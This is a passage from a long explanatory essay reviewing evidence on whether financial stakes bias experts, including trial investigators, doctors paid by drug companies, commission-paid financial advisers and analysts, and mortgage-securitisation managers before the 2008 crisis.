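Genovo existed to market Wilson's discoveries, so he was probably confident in them before he owned shares. Selection of this kind could also explain much of the statistical evidence. Companies look for investigators who know the field and think the drug is worth testing. A doctor who expects a drug to succeed will be more willing to advise its maker, join the company or hold its stock. If these doctors are good judges, their trials will succeed more often.

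Ahn and colleagues accept that companies seek out experts, but say that this doesn't explain why the experts' trials come out positive. It would explain it if experts don't just know about the drug but can also tell which drugs will work, and choose to test those.

An investigator who was convinced from the start that the product works might also design or analyse a trial too generously. The results would then be biased, but the money wouldn't be the cause, and selling the shares wouldn't remove the bias.

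Comparing trials of the same drugs, as Oostrom did for funding, would address the possibility that shareholders work on better drugs. Comparing doctors within a single trial would be better still. Large trials take place at many hospitals under one protocol, and the company publishes or withholds the results as a whole. If hospitals where the local investigator owns shares reported larger benefits or fewer side effects than the others, neither the quality of the drug nor selective publication could explain the gap, though differences between the hospitals' patients might.

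It is harder to tell whether a stake sways investigators or whether they acquired it because they already believed in the drug. Researchers would need to know what each investigator expected of the drug before acquiring the stake, or find stakes that changed for reasons unrelated to the investigator's views, as could happen in a merger. Suppose a doctor owns shares in one company while testing another company's drug, and the first company buys the second. She now gains if the drug succeeds, although she didn't buy her shares because of her opinion of it. If her assessments of patients became more favourable after the merger, and those of colleagues without shares didn't, that would be good evidence that the stake had changed her judgment. The existing studies can't be used this way, because they record whether an investigator had a financial tie but not when it began or what it was worth.

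## Doctors' prescribing after small gifts, large fees and ownership stakes

Research on doctors' everyday prescribing has better data on what each financial tie was worth. Since August 2013, US law has required drug and device companies to report the amount, date and purpose of their payments to doctors, and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. Researchers can link these payments to the prescriptions the same doctors write for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

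Between 2015 and 2017, 67% of US physicians received at least one payment from a drug company (I.M. Matters, *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds*, 2020). Most of these payments are meals, typically a lunch that a sales representative brings to the doctor's office while she talks about a drug. A few doctors receive thousands of dollars for speaking or consulting, and some own part of a business that profits from the treatments they choose. Comparing these groups can help test whether bias grows with the size of the stake.

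### A single sponsored meal

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) covered nearly 280,000 doctors and four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. For each drug, it compared how often doctors who had received one meal promoting it, and doctors who had received none, chose it over others of the same type. The average meal cost less than $20. After adjustment for specialty, practice setting and prescription volume, doctors who had received a meal had higher odds of choosing the promoted drug: 1.18 times as high for a statin, 1.52 and 1.70 for two blood-pressure drugs, and 2.18 for an antidepressant, desvenlafaxine.

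Desvenlafaxine has the largest of these odds ratios, but it was also the drug that doctors prescribed least. It made up 0.6% of prescriptions for its type of antidepressant, and multiplying the odds by 2.18 raises that share to about 1.3%. The statin had an 8.8% share, which an odds ratio of 1.18 would raise to about 10.2%. The statin's smaller odds ratio therefore represents more extra prescriptions per hundred, about 1.4 compared with 0.7.

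The timing is a more serious problem, because the payment records run only from August to December 2013, while the prescriptions cover the whole year. A doctor whose first recorded lunch was in November had already written most of the prescriptions the study counted. Representatives may have visited doctors who already liked the drug, and DeJong and colleagues call the result an association rather than cause and effect.

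*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Doctors who received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 had 57.8 more insulin claims in 2017 than similar doctors who received none. But their claims rose by only 2.4 more than the other doctors' between 2016 and 2017, so most of the gap already existed in the year of the payment. Payments from earlier years may have created some of that gap, so 2.4 could underestimate the payments' effect, but 57.8 is almost certainly much too high.

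### The same doctors before and after a payment

A better method is to compare each doctor's prescribing of a drug before and after a payment related to that drug, so that a doctor who always liked the drug doesn't distort the result. Carey, Lieber and Miller did this in a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Public Economics*, using other doctors' prescribing to allow for general trends. Prescribing by paid and unpaid doctors followed similar trends until the payment, after which the paid doctors began to prescribe more. Agha and Zeltzer (2019), in *Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks*, report that Carey and her co-authors found an increase of 4% per payment.

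Carey, Lieber and Miller also found that when major drugs lost their patents and cheap copies arrived, doctors who had taken the maker's money switched their patients to the copies just as quickly as other doctors. This fits Kunda's claim that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, since it is hard to justify paying several times as much for the same molecule. We would also expect this result if companies stop promoting a drug when its patent ends.

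Agha and Zeltzer used a similar method to study prescribing of three new anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, between 2014 and 2016. Their study is the most useful on payment size because it estimates the effects of meals and fees separately, for the same drugs in the same years. The median meal was worth $13, and the median speaking or consulting fee was more than $2,000. A doctor's prescribing of the drug rose by 5% for each three-month period in which she received a meal and by 6% for each one in which she received a fee.

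Doctors who later received payments were already increasing their use of these drugs, so Agha and Zeltzer had to subtract that earlier trend. Their estimates would be wrong if the trend would have changed around the time of the first payment anyway.

### Cardiologists near strict hospitals

*No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) studied about 12,250 cardiologists and two brand-name statins, Lipitor and Crestor. Some teaching hospitals restrict contact between their doctors and sales representatives. Companies then have less reason to send representatives to the area, so cardiologists who practise nearby but don't work for the hospital also receive fewer meals. The hospital's policy changes how many meals these cardiologists get for reasons unrelated to their own opinion of statins.

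On this evidence, a relationship with the company that includes meals raises the average cardiologist's prescribing of its statin by 34%. Cutting the patient's share of the price by $28, from about $33 a month, would have had about the same effect. The effect of the relationship was nearly twice the average for doctors at the 90th percentile and indistinguishable from zero for those at the 10th.

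The 34% estimate relies on the assumption that areas with strict hospitals don't differ in other ways that affect prescribing. Grennan and colleagues found it particularly important to compare doctors in similar markets. Their first draft, *Physician-Industry Interactions* (2018), estimated the effect at 73%. The estimate fell by about half between drafts, so it deserves some caution, though both versions imply a large effect from a few lunches.

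The 34% and 5% estimates are closer than they seem because they measure different things. Grennan and colleagues estimate the effect of a whole relationship, while Agha and Zeltzer estimate the effect of each additional quarter with a meal. Doctors in the anticoagulant study who received meals did so in four quarters on average, so the total effect would be about 20%.

### From a $13 meal to a $2,000 fee

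| Payment | Typical size | Comparison | Change in prescribing of the promoted drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meal (DeJong and colleagues) | Under $20 | Doctors with and without a meal | Odds 1.18 to 2.18 times as high |
| Any one payment (Carey, Lieber and Miller) | Mostly meals | Same doctors, before and after | About 4% more |
| A quarter with a meal (Agha and Zeltzer) | Median $13 a meal | Same doctors, before and after | 5% more |
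| A quarter with a fee (Agha and Zeltzer) | Median over $2,000 a fee | Same doctors, before and after | 6% more |
| A relationship that includes meals (Grennan and colleagues) | Median $25 to $54 a year from each company | Doctors near strict and lenient hospitals | 34% more |

A fee worth about 150 times as much as a meal raised prescribing by almost the same percentage. But doctors who received fees already prescribed the drugs to far more patients, 5.94 a quarter in the Medicare sample compared with 1.11 for doctors who received meals. A fee therefore added about six times as many patients as a meal, 0.37 a quarter against 0.06, which is still far less than the 150-fold difference in money. Scaled up to all patients, Agha and Zeltzer's figures imply about two extra patients a quarter for each doctor who gets a fee, and one for every three doctors who get a meal.

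However, the doctors who received fees were different from those who received meals. Companies paid fees to fewer than 1% of doctors, mostly heart specialists with many colleagues. A doctor hired to speak about a drug probably already thinks well of it, so the fee has less room to change what they prescribe. The doctors who usually got lunch might have responded more strongly to $2,000 than the specialists did. Doctors who received fees also prescribed less of the rival anticoagulants, while those who received meals did not.

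Other studies report a clearer difference between small and large benefits. In DeJong and colleagues' data, meals costing more than $20 were associated with higher prescribing than cheaper ones, but 2 Minute Medicine's *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications* (2016) gives the additional odds ratios as only 1.02 to 1.13, with no such pattern for desvenlafaxine. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a systematic review, covers requests to add a company's drug to a hospital's approved list. Doctors who had taken money to attend the company's symposia or do research made more of these requests, but those who had only eaten its lunches did not make significantly more. A formal request is a more deliberate act than a prescription, so a free lunch may not be enough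 to prompt one.

*Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 89 of the analyses, doctors who received payments from a drug company prescribed more of that company's drugs, more brand-name drugs or more expensive ones, and no study found only null results. Twenty-five studies also found that larger or more frequent payments went with larger differences in prescribing. The reviewers think this suggests that the payments cause these differences.

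That inference is weaker than it would be in a drug experiment, because the companies, not researchers, choose the dose. If they spend most on the doctors who prescribe most, or who have the most patients, a dose-response relationship will appear even if the money has no effect on prescribing. Mitchell and colleagues rated 21 of the 36 studies as having a serious risk of bias. A 2026 review of painkiller prescribing, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, found the same kind of relationship across eight studies and gives the same warning about targeting.

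### Urologists who own radiation machines

A doctor who has accepted a meal from a drug company earns nothing more when a patient takes the company's drug, whereas a doctor who owns medical equipment earns money each time she recommends using it.

In a 2013 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the health economist Jean Mitchell studied urologists whose practices owned machines for intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT), which shapes the beam to the tumour. Men with prostate cancer can often choose between surgery, several kinds of radiation, and monitoring without treatment. Urologists diagnose the cancer and advise on this choice. Medicare paid generously for IMRT, and an exception in US law allowed urologists to refer patients to their own practice's machines.

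Mitchell used Medicare claims from 2005 to 2010 to compare 35 urology groups that acquired intensity-modulated radiation therapy (IMRT) with 35 similar private groups that didn't. Among the groups that acquired it, the share of patients treated with IMRT rose from 13.1% before ownership to 32.3% during it. In the other groups, it rose from 14.3% to 15.6%. After adjustment for differences between patients and practices, ownership added 16.4 percentage points, roughly doubling the rate these groups would otherwise have reached. In a second comparison, use stayed at 8% among urologists employed at 11 major cancer centres but rose by 33 percentage points in 11 matched groups of owners.

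This change is much larger than any reliable estimate for meals or fees. Because Mitchell measured use before and after the purchase, a long-standing preference for radiation can't explain it. But a practice chooses when to buy a machine, and is likely to buy one when its doctors have come to believe in the treatment or expect to use it more. Owning a machine also makes it more convenient to send patients to it. Both would raise IMRT use even if the doctors ignored the profit. The study also has its own conflict of interest, because it was funded by the American Society for Radiation Oncology, whose members compete with urologists for these patients. However, the claims data are hard to manipulate and the gap is large.

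### Surgeons who sell the implants they use

Spinal surgeons have had a similar arrangement, called a physician-owned distributor. They own a company that sells screws, rods and plates to the hospitals where they operate. The surgeon chooses the implant, the hospital pays for it, and the surgeon gets part of the profit.

The inspector general of the US health department reported in October 2013 that these distributors had supplied implants for nearly one in five of the spinal fusions that hospitals billed to Medicare in 2011. When hospitals began buying from them, the number of spinal operations there grew faster than at hospitals overall. Operations that used the distributors' implants involved fewer devices than other operations, which isn't what one would expect if the owners were trying to sell as many devices as possible, but the devices cost no less per operation.

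The inspector general compared hospitals, so the report can't show whether the extra operations were unnecessary. A surgeon with a share in a distributor might move her patients to a hospital that buys from it. That hospital would then perform more operations even if no more patients had surgery overall. Distributors may also have sought out hospitals where spinal surgery was already expanding. Jean Mitchell's study is better evidence that ownership changes what doctors recommend, because it tracks the owners' own treatment choices.

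### Why a small gift might influence a doctor

In 2003, professional guidelines mostly allowed doctors to accept small gifts and discouraged large ones. Dana and Loewenstein, two researchers who study judgment, argued in *JAMA* that year that this made sense only if bias were a deliberate choice, since a doctor would be unlikely to knowingly compromise her judgment for a pen or a pizza. They argued that the bias is unconscious, as in motivated reasoning, and that a small gift can cause it by making the doctor listen more generously to the person who gave it.

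Reciprocity, the sense that one ought to return a favour, could work in the same way. After a free lunch, doctors may feel warmer towards the company's representative, remember her arguments better and look less hard for flaws in them, though few would think they owed the company a prescription. Accepting $2,000 would give a doctor reason to ask herself whether it had affected her, but accepting a sandwich probably wouldn't. This could help explain why the effect grows so slowly with the amount.

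Some evidence suggests that doctors don't notice the influence. In a 2001 survey of trainee doctors by Steinman and colleagues, 61% said that promotions didn't affect their own prescribing, but only 16% said the same of other doctors. In a case described in the review that covered requests to hospitals, doctors who attended a company's all-expenses-paid symposium roughly tripled their prescribing of two of its drugs, yet insisted that the trip had made no difference. Some of them may have noticed the influence and preferred not to admit it.

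Reciprocity and wanting a particular answer to be true are two different mechanisms, and the evidence on meals is mainly about reciprocity. A shareholder doesn't owe anyone a favour, so her bias, if she has one, comes from what she wants to be true. The radiation study is therefore closer to her situation than any study of meals.

### Sales talk and targeting

Companies say that sales visits educate doctors about new drugs. If so, prescribing might rise after a visit only because the doctor learned something. This problem affects every study of meals, because the representative who brings lunch also gives the sales talk.

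Agha and Zeltzer tested this by looking at which patients received the extra prescriptions. Anticoagulants prevent strokes but can cause dangerous bleeding, and doctors have a standard score for judging that risk. Each quarter with a meal increased prescriptions by 1.7% for patients at high and low risk of bleeding alike, whereas better-informed doctors should have prescribed fewer anticoagulants to the high-risk patients. The first payment had no larger effect than later ones, which suggests that representatives weren't mainly passing on news, though some doctors had probably received payments before the records began.

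Payments also influence doctors who don't receive them. After a doctor received a fee, unpaid colleagues who shared patients with him each prescribed about 2% more of the drug. They may have copied his choices, listened to his advice or renewed his prescriptions. The average recipient had more than 60 such colleagues, so together they added more prescriptions than he did. Studies that compare paid doctors with unpaid ones can therefore understate the effect, because the money has influenced some of the unpaid doctors too.

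More prescribing isn't always worse for patients, and in two studies the harm seems to have been modest. Doctors prescribe statins to fewer people than guidelines recommend, and Grennan and colleagues calculate that the meals probably benefited patients on balance, even though they moved some from cheap drugs to expensive ones. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that doctors chose slightly less effective drugs after a payment, but the difference was too small to matter much clinically.

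Companies don't always target the same kind of doctor. For insulin and anticoagulants, they favoured doctors who already prescribed the drug heavily or were increasing their use of it, so simple comparisons overstate the effect of payments. For statins, they favoured cardiologists who would otherwise have prescribed less of the company's drug than average. Cardiologists who received meals in 2011 gave the company's statin a slightly smaller share of their prescriptions than those who didn't (3.3% against 3.6%), so a simple comparison would have missed the effect. The companies also picked doctors who were easy to influence. For most of the doctors they passed over, Grennan and colleagues can't rule out that a meal would have brought in no extra revenue.

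### The dose-response at larger stakes

The effect of meals and fees on prescribing grows much more slowly than the amount of money. A few dollars have a measurable effect, and about 150 times as much money has a similar effect in percentage terms, or about six times the effect in number of patients. A policy that ignores meals therefore misses a real influence. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres that writes treatment guidelines, has such a policy, according to *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* (2026).

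This shallow curve shouldn't be extended to shares, which differ from fees in kind as well as in size because the owner profits from each recommendation. Ownership of a radiation machine was followed by a doubling in use, but Jean Mitchell compared owners with non-owners, so her study can't show whether a urologist with a 20% share of the machine recommends it more than one with a 2% share. Researchers have also studied the largest payments less than the lunches. *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators* (2026) notes that research funding is the largest category in Open Payments by value and has been studied relatively little.

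So we don't know how bias changes with the size of an equity stake. But the evidence makes it unlikely that a stake a thousand times larger produces a thousand times the bias, if only because a doctor who already recommends a treatment to all her patients can't recommend it to any more of them.

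## Financial advisers, brokers and analysts paid by what they recommend

Financial advisers invest their own savings, so researchers can compare what they sell with what they buy. Prescribing data don't allow the same comparison, because a cardiologist, for example, doesn't usually take the anticoagulant she prescribes. Many advisers charge clients nothing directly and instead earn commissions from fund companies and insurers. Some products pay higher commissions than others, so the best product for the client may not be the one that pays the adviser most.

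### Shoppers who tested the advice

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) is an audit study in which trained people visited advisers in the United States as customers and recorded what the advisers recommended. These customers presented different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected return-chasing, or buying whatever has recently gone up, which benefits advisers financially. Others went against the advisers' interests because they held company stock or a diversified set of index funds, which track a whole market at low cost.

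The advisers encouraged return chasing and urged shoppers with index funds to switch to actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments and charge higher fees. Advisers who cared only about the client would have discouraged return chasing and not suggested the switch. The advice was good for the advisers' income, but the shoppers could not tell whether the advisers believed it. Many investors who earn no commission think that a good manager can beat the market.

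Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, studied life insurance in India, where bad advice is easier to identify. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole-life and endowment policies also pay customers who survive, but they cost far more. In their 2013 draft, they compared prices for a 35-year-old man seeking 500,000 rupees of cover. An endowment policy cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, while a term policy cost 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years. If he bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates at 8%, he would finish with 50% more money and have better cover every year.

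Agents have a strong reason to sell him the endowment policy anyway. At one insurer, first-year commissions could reach 35% of the premium for policies that include savings and 25% for term policies. At those rates, the endowment policy would earn its seller about 8,800 rupees in the first year, and the term policy about 700.

In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent recommended a whole-life or endowment policy. The researchers then had the shoppers say they wanted cover against risk and preferred to save in a bank, but agents still recommended term insurance in only 9% of visits. In the main experiment, when the shopper needed term insurance, 5% of agents recommended only term insurance and 74% recommended only whole-life insurance.

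Agents also went along with customers' mistakes. Anagol and colleagues randomly varied what the shoppers said they needed and which policy they said they had heard was good. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation when shoppers said they needed cheap cover, and 10 points more likely when shoppers said they had heard term insurance was good. In both cases, agents mostly recommended it alongside a whole-life policy, which makes little sense for someone who only wants cover.

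The study had no comparison group of agents without commissions, so these figures don't prove that commissions caused the bad advice. A rule change provides better evidence. From July 2010, agents had to disclose their commissions on policies linked to the stock market, but not on whole-life policies. Just after the change, they recommended the stock-linked policies much less often and turned to whole-life policies with higher, undisclosed commissions. The rule gave them no new reason to think the stock-linked policies were bad for customers, so they were probably reacting to what customers would now learn about their pay.

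Agents' limited knowledge of the products also contributed to the poor advice. One agent offered a shopper "term insurance" that was in fact a whole-life policy. Anagol and colleagues added a survey of agents in their 2017 paper and concluded from it that the poor advice reflected both commissions and this lack of knowledge.

### What Canadian advisers bought for themselves

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, tested whether advisers in Canada put their own savings into the kinds of funds they recommended. These advisers earned commissions on mutual funds and had no fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put clients' interests first. According to a November 2016 draft, the data came from two firms and covered the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers and those of about 488,000 clients from 1999 to 2013.

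The advisers bought much the same funds as their clients. The funds in their portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for clients. More than 80% of an adviser's purchases were of funds that his clients already held or bought in the same month. In an April 2016 draft with a slightly larger sample, Linnainmaa and colleagues report that index funds made up only 1.1% of advisers' investments and 1.4% of clients'.

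After fees, advisers and clients both earned about 3 percentage points a year less than expected for the risks they took.

The similarity came from the advisers, not just from clients choosing like-minded advisers. When an adviser died, retired or resigned, the firm typically moved all of his clients to someone else, and the clients' trading changed to match the new adviser's style. But the correlations between an adviser's own habits and those common among his clients were modest, from 0.14 to 0.29 depending on the habit, so other factors, including commissions, may explain some of the variation in advice.

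In *Retail Financial Advice* (2014), Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues used related data to study how much risk clients took and how heavily they favoured Canadian shares. The best predictor of both was how the adviser invested his own money. Commissions don't obviously explain why some advisers favour Canadian shares much more than others.

### Whether the advisers were pretending

One reason an adviser might buy a fund he doesn't believe in is that he collects the commission on his own purchases, which works as a discount. Linnainmaa and colleagues assumed that advisers kept 78% of these commissions and their firms took the rest. Even with this money included, the advisers did about as badly as their clients, so the discount wasn't enough to make the funds good investments.

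Advisers probably weren't buying the funds they recommended just to reassure clients, who could see an adviser's portfolio only if he chose to show it. Advisers with the largest savings had the most to lose by pretending, yet they invested even more like their clients than other advisers did. An adviser who only wanted to reassure his clients could also have copied their portfolios exactly, and the average adviser would have earned more by doing so. When advisers bought something different, they tended to choose funds with even higher fees and stronger recent returns.

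The best evidence that advisers believed in what they recommended is how they invested after leaving the industry. They no longer had clients to persuade, but they kept chasing returns and investing in expensive, actively managed funds. Return chasing involves new purchases, so this can't all be due to advisers forgetting to sell old holdings.

Alternatively, the firms may have pressed their advisers to promote certain funds, and the advisers may have believed the sales pitch themselves. Clients' characteristics explained 1.0% of the variation in return chasing. Adding the firm raised this to 1.1%, and adding the individual adviser raised it to 16.5%. Because the firm added so little, it's unlikely that one firm was pushing much harder than the other. But with only two firms, the comparison can't detect a sales culture that they shared.

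The records also cover only the accounts that advisers held at their own firm, so an adviser could have kept index funds elsewhere. Canadian financial firms gave Previtero funding for the research, which concludes that removing conflicts of interest may help clients less than policymakers hope. That conclusion suits the industry, but it is based on records of real trades, which are harder to distort than survey answers.

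On balance, the evidence is good that most of these advisers believed in what they sold.

### Where the belief came from

Advisers may believe in active management because people who already think it works are more likely to become advisers, as Linnainmaa and colleagues point out in the April 2016 draft. Firms may also prefer to hire believers, or teach the belief to new recruits. Alternatively, commissions may have produced the belief over years of selling, through motivated reasoning and repeating the case for active funds to clients every week.

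Advisers' behavior after leaving can't distinguish between these possibilities. An adviser who had only kept quiet about his doubts to earn commissions should have switched to index funds once the commissions stopped. But if the commissions had changed his mind, he might have stayed convinced, since people don't usually re-examine a belief just because they no longer earn money from it.

Investors who manage their own money also chase returns and favour active funds, so people can make these mistakes without any commission. That makes selection and ordinary error more plausible explanations, but it doesn't rule out an effect from commissions.

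Even without changing anyone's mind, commissions might have filled the profession with advisers who believed in expensive funds. About 19% of the Canadian advisers with five or fewer clients left each year, compared with about 1% of those with more than 100, presumably in part because advisers with so few clients couldn't make a living. An adviser who recommended cheap index funds would have earned less from each client and might also have had to leave. Commissions would then be responsible for much of the bad advice, even though every remaining adviser was sincere.

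To find out, researchers would need to see what people invested in before they became advisers. If their savings were already in expensive active funds, selection would be the likely explanation. If they moved into these funds during their first months of training, the training would be a more likely explanation. A gradual shift that was largest among the advisers who earned the most commission would suggest that the money had changed their beliefs.

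### Analysts with two audiences

Stock analysts provide another way to test sincerity because they publish both a recommendation to buy, hold or sell a company's shares and a forecast of its earnings. An analyst's employer may want to underwrite the company's shares (manage their sale to investors for a fee). A harsh recommendation could lose the employer that business, a problem US regulators tried to address in a 2003 settlement.

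The economists Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared analysts' stock recommendations with their earnings forecasts in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014). They reasoned that an analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company will be too optimistic in both, while one who exaggerates for gain will do so mainly in the recommendations, because small investors are easier to influence than professionals. Their 2007 research had found that small traders took recommendations literally and bought shares after a "buy", while large traders didn't react to a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Professionals focus more on the earnings forecasts, which anyone can check when the company reports its results.

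Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that analysts whose firms had underwritten a company's shares gave it more favorable recommendations than other analysts did, but made less optimistic earnings forecasts. Sincere enthusiasm for the company should have raised the forecasts too, so it doesn't explain this pattern, whether the enthusiasm came before the business relationship or resulted from it.

An analyst can honestly recommend a company with modest earnings prospects if its shares are cheap enough. That could explain some cases, but it's hard to see why analysts with underwriting ties would keep finding such bargains when other analysts didn't.

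The forecasts may not have been sincere either. Executives like to announce earnings that beat expectations, and an analyst can help them by setting a low forecast shortly beforehand. The gap between the two judgments is therefore good evidence that analysts acted strategically, but we can't tell from it what they thought of the company.

The Indian audits include a weaker test of the same kind. According to a policy memo from IFMR LEAD (2011), a research organisation, agents were 14 percentage points less likely to recommend whole-life insurance to shoppers who showed that they understood insurance well. This looks strategic, since the agents gave worse advice to people less able to spot it. But an agent could sincerely think that a knowledgeable customer will manage her own savings and that others need a policy that forces them to save.

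### What experts' own money can establish

Linnainmaa and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Levitt and Syverson, which found that estate agents kept their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them at higher prices. The agents seem to have known that waiting would bring a higher price.

In a 2015 study by Dvorak, consultants designed retirement plans for clients that closely resembled the plans they offered their own staff, but the funds that appeared only in the clients' plans were more expensive. A consultant can evidently believe in most of what he recommends and still overcharge on the rest. Other researchers have also examined experts' own choices, by studying bankers who bought homes before the 2008 crisis.

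A mismatch between experts' advice and their own choices isn't always a sign of dishonesty, because they and their clients may need different things. An estate agent may be in less of a hurry to move than her clients, and a well-paid adviser can reasonably take more risk than a pensioner. A match is informative only if the expert was free to choose differently, which vesting and lock-ups can prevent.

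Advisers who invest their own money the way they advise clients to can still give bad advice. The Canadian advisers should have had a strong motive to choose well, because their own retirement savings were at stake, but they still fell short by about 3 percentage points a year. Fund returns vary so much that a shortfall of this size is hard to notice in any one year, so the advisers may never have learned from experience that they were wrong. A client who asked what his adviser owned could have received an honest and reassuring answer. He would also have paid about 2.7% a year in fees, the average that Foerster and colleagues found. That is 1.7 percentage points more than the cost of a fund that automatically adjusts its mix of shares and bonds as the investor ages.

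## Bankers' own money before the 2008 financial crisis

House prices in twenty large US metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. Mortgage securitisation helped make the boom possible. A bank buys thousands of loans and sells investors bonds funded by the borrowers' repayments. The original lender gets its money back at once and investors bear most of the losses from later defaults, so the lender has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay.

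The bankers who created and traded these bonds earned large bonuses during the boom. In 2011, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, wrote that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions". One of its minority reports replied that warning signs are most visible in hindsight. If the majority was right, many bankers were selling investors bonds they knew were dangerous. We can check what bankers believed by looking at their own home purchases, much as we could with the Canadian advisers' savings, because nobody's bonus depended on buying a house.

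### Four hundred securitisation managers

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied 400 people who worked in mortgage securitisation, drawn from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most were vice presidents, managing directors or similar at banks, mortgage lenders and investment firms. The sample deliberately included more people from the firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. These managers priced mortgage bonds and judged how likely many mortgages were to default together. Lawsuits later exposed emails calling such bonds garbage, written mostly by people in jobs like these and rarely by top executives.

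The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts and 400 lawyers. The analysts worked for similar firms and also benefited from the boom, but they covered large companies other than housebuilders, so they had no special knowledge of mortgages. The lawyers didn't practise property law, and they matched the managers in age and location.

Deeds, tax assessments and mortgage records show who bought or sold a home, when, and usually for how much. Cheng and colleagues used a database of these records to work out which homes each person owned between 2000 and 2010. The database also covers people who never owned a home, so the researchers could count those who chose not to buy. If someone sold one home and bought another within six months, the researchers treated this as a move and compared the prices to see whether the new home was more expensive. They then divided the number of transactions of each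 type by the number of people who could have made one that year.

### Selling early or holding back

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether managers were cautious, by looking at whether those who owned homes bought additional ones or moved to more expensive ones. A manager who was sure that prices were too high might still have kept his home, because moving is expensive and disruptive and he might not have known when prices would fall. Not buying a holiday flat would have been much easier. The researchers excluded first homes, because people often buy these when they reach a certain stage of life, whatever they think of the market.

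Adding up the annual rates for 2004 to 2006, the last years of the boom, gives these totals:

| Transactions per 100 homeowners, 2004 to 2006 | Securitisation managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Bought an additional home or moved to a more expensive one | 29 | 22 | 20 |

The managers sold less than either group and bought more. Most of the single-year differences are small enough to be due to chance. The clearest difference is in 2005, when the managers made 12 such purchases per 100 homeowners and the analysts made 7. That gap remains significant after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, but the gap between the managers and the lawyers, who made 8, does not. So there is good evidence that the managers were no more cautious than other well-paid people, but weaker evidence that they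 were less cautious.

Cheng and colleagues also estimated how trading homes had affected each person's returns, compared with keeping whatever they owned in 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points and the analysts' and lawyers' returns by 2.0. Only the gap between the managers and the analysts is statistically significant. The calculation assumes that everyone paid in cash, so it probably understates how much worse the managers did.

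Of the 400 managers, 161 worked on the sell side, which issued the bonds, and the rest worked for investors who bought them. The sellers should have been the most likely to know that the bonds were bad, but they lost 6 percentage points more than the buyers did by trading in homes. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis did 6.7 points worse than those at the firms that held up best. Compared with local analysts, managers were also keener to buy extra homes in 2004 and 2005 in Southern California than in New York, even though California had the bigger bubble. That comparison is less reliable because the Californian group contained only 52 people.

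These differences would appear if the people who gained most from the boom came to believe in it most, but they could also appear if optimists had chosen to work in sales or at the firms that bet most heavily on housing. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't show why the managers lacked awareness.

### Other reasons to buy a house

The managers seem to have expected their high incomes to last. They had more money to spend, which could explain why they bought homes even if they knew prices would fall. Among those who bought, average income was 37% higher in 2004 to 2006 than in the previous four years, compared with a rise of 16% for the analysts. But a manager who expected housing to crash would also have expected his bonuses to stop, and should have chosen a cheaper home relative to his income. The average price the managers paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, much as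 it did for the analysts. The income figures come from mortgage applications and are unreliable, but in 2007 and 2008 the managers also resold the homes they had bought in the boom much faster than the other groups did, largely because of job losses.

A buyer who fears a crash can also pass some of the risk to the lender by borrowing nearly the whole price. The managers didn't do this. The typical buyer in each of the three groups borrowed about 80%. The managers also didn't favour states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. Property records wouldn't show whether they bet against housing in other ways, such as by shorting housebuilders' shares, but it would have been simpler for them not to buy a second home.

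A more serious limitation is that the managers weren't subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans backed the worst bonds. A trader could think those loans were terrible and still expect his own house to gain value. The home purchases therefore don't rule out that some managers knowingly sold bad bonds. Cheng and colleagues wrote in a March 2013 version of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* that if Wall Street helped to relax lending standards, it did so without expecting a wider crash.

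### Property lawyers who bought less

An April 2012 draft of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* includes some evidence that some people could have seen the crash coming. Its sample was smaller, with 207 managers, but it had an extra group of 81 property lawyers. Between 2004 and 2010, these lawyers' trading in homes outperformed the managers' by 2.6 percentage points and other lawyers' by 2.3.

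From 2004 to 2006, the roughly 60 property lawyers who owned homes sold 12 without replacing them, while the roughly 150 managers who owned homes sold 8. Part of this gap is because more of the property lawyers owned second homes, which are easier to give up, and after adjustment the gap could be due to chance. None of the property lawyers without a home bought one in 2004 or 2005, though there were only 23 of them each year. At the other lawyers' rates, about five would have bought.

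Cheng and colleagues suggested that property lawyers understood the market but were less prone to groupthink because they weren't parties to the deals. The comparison with other lawyers makes it less likely that the result only reflects lawyers being more cautious than bankers. But 81 people is a small sample, and this comparison doesn't appear in the 2014 article. Property lawyers also tend to earn more when more homes are sold, so they had a stake in the boom too, though probably a smaller one.

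### Bank chiefs with most of their wealth in the bank

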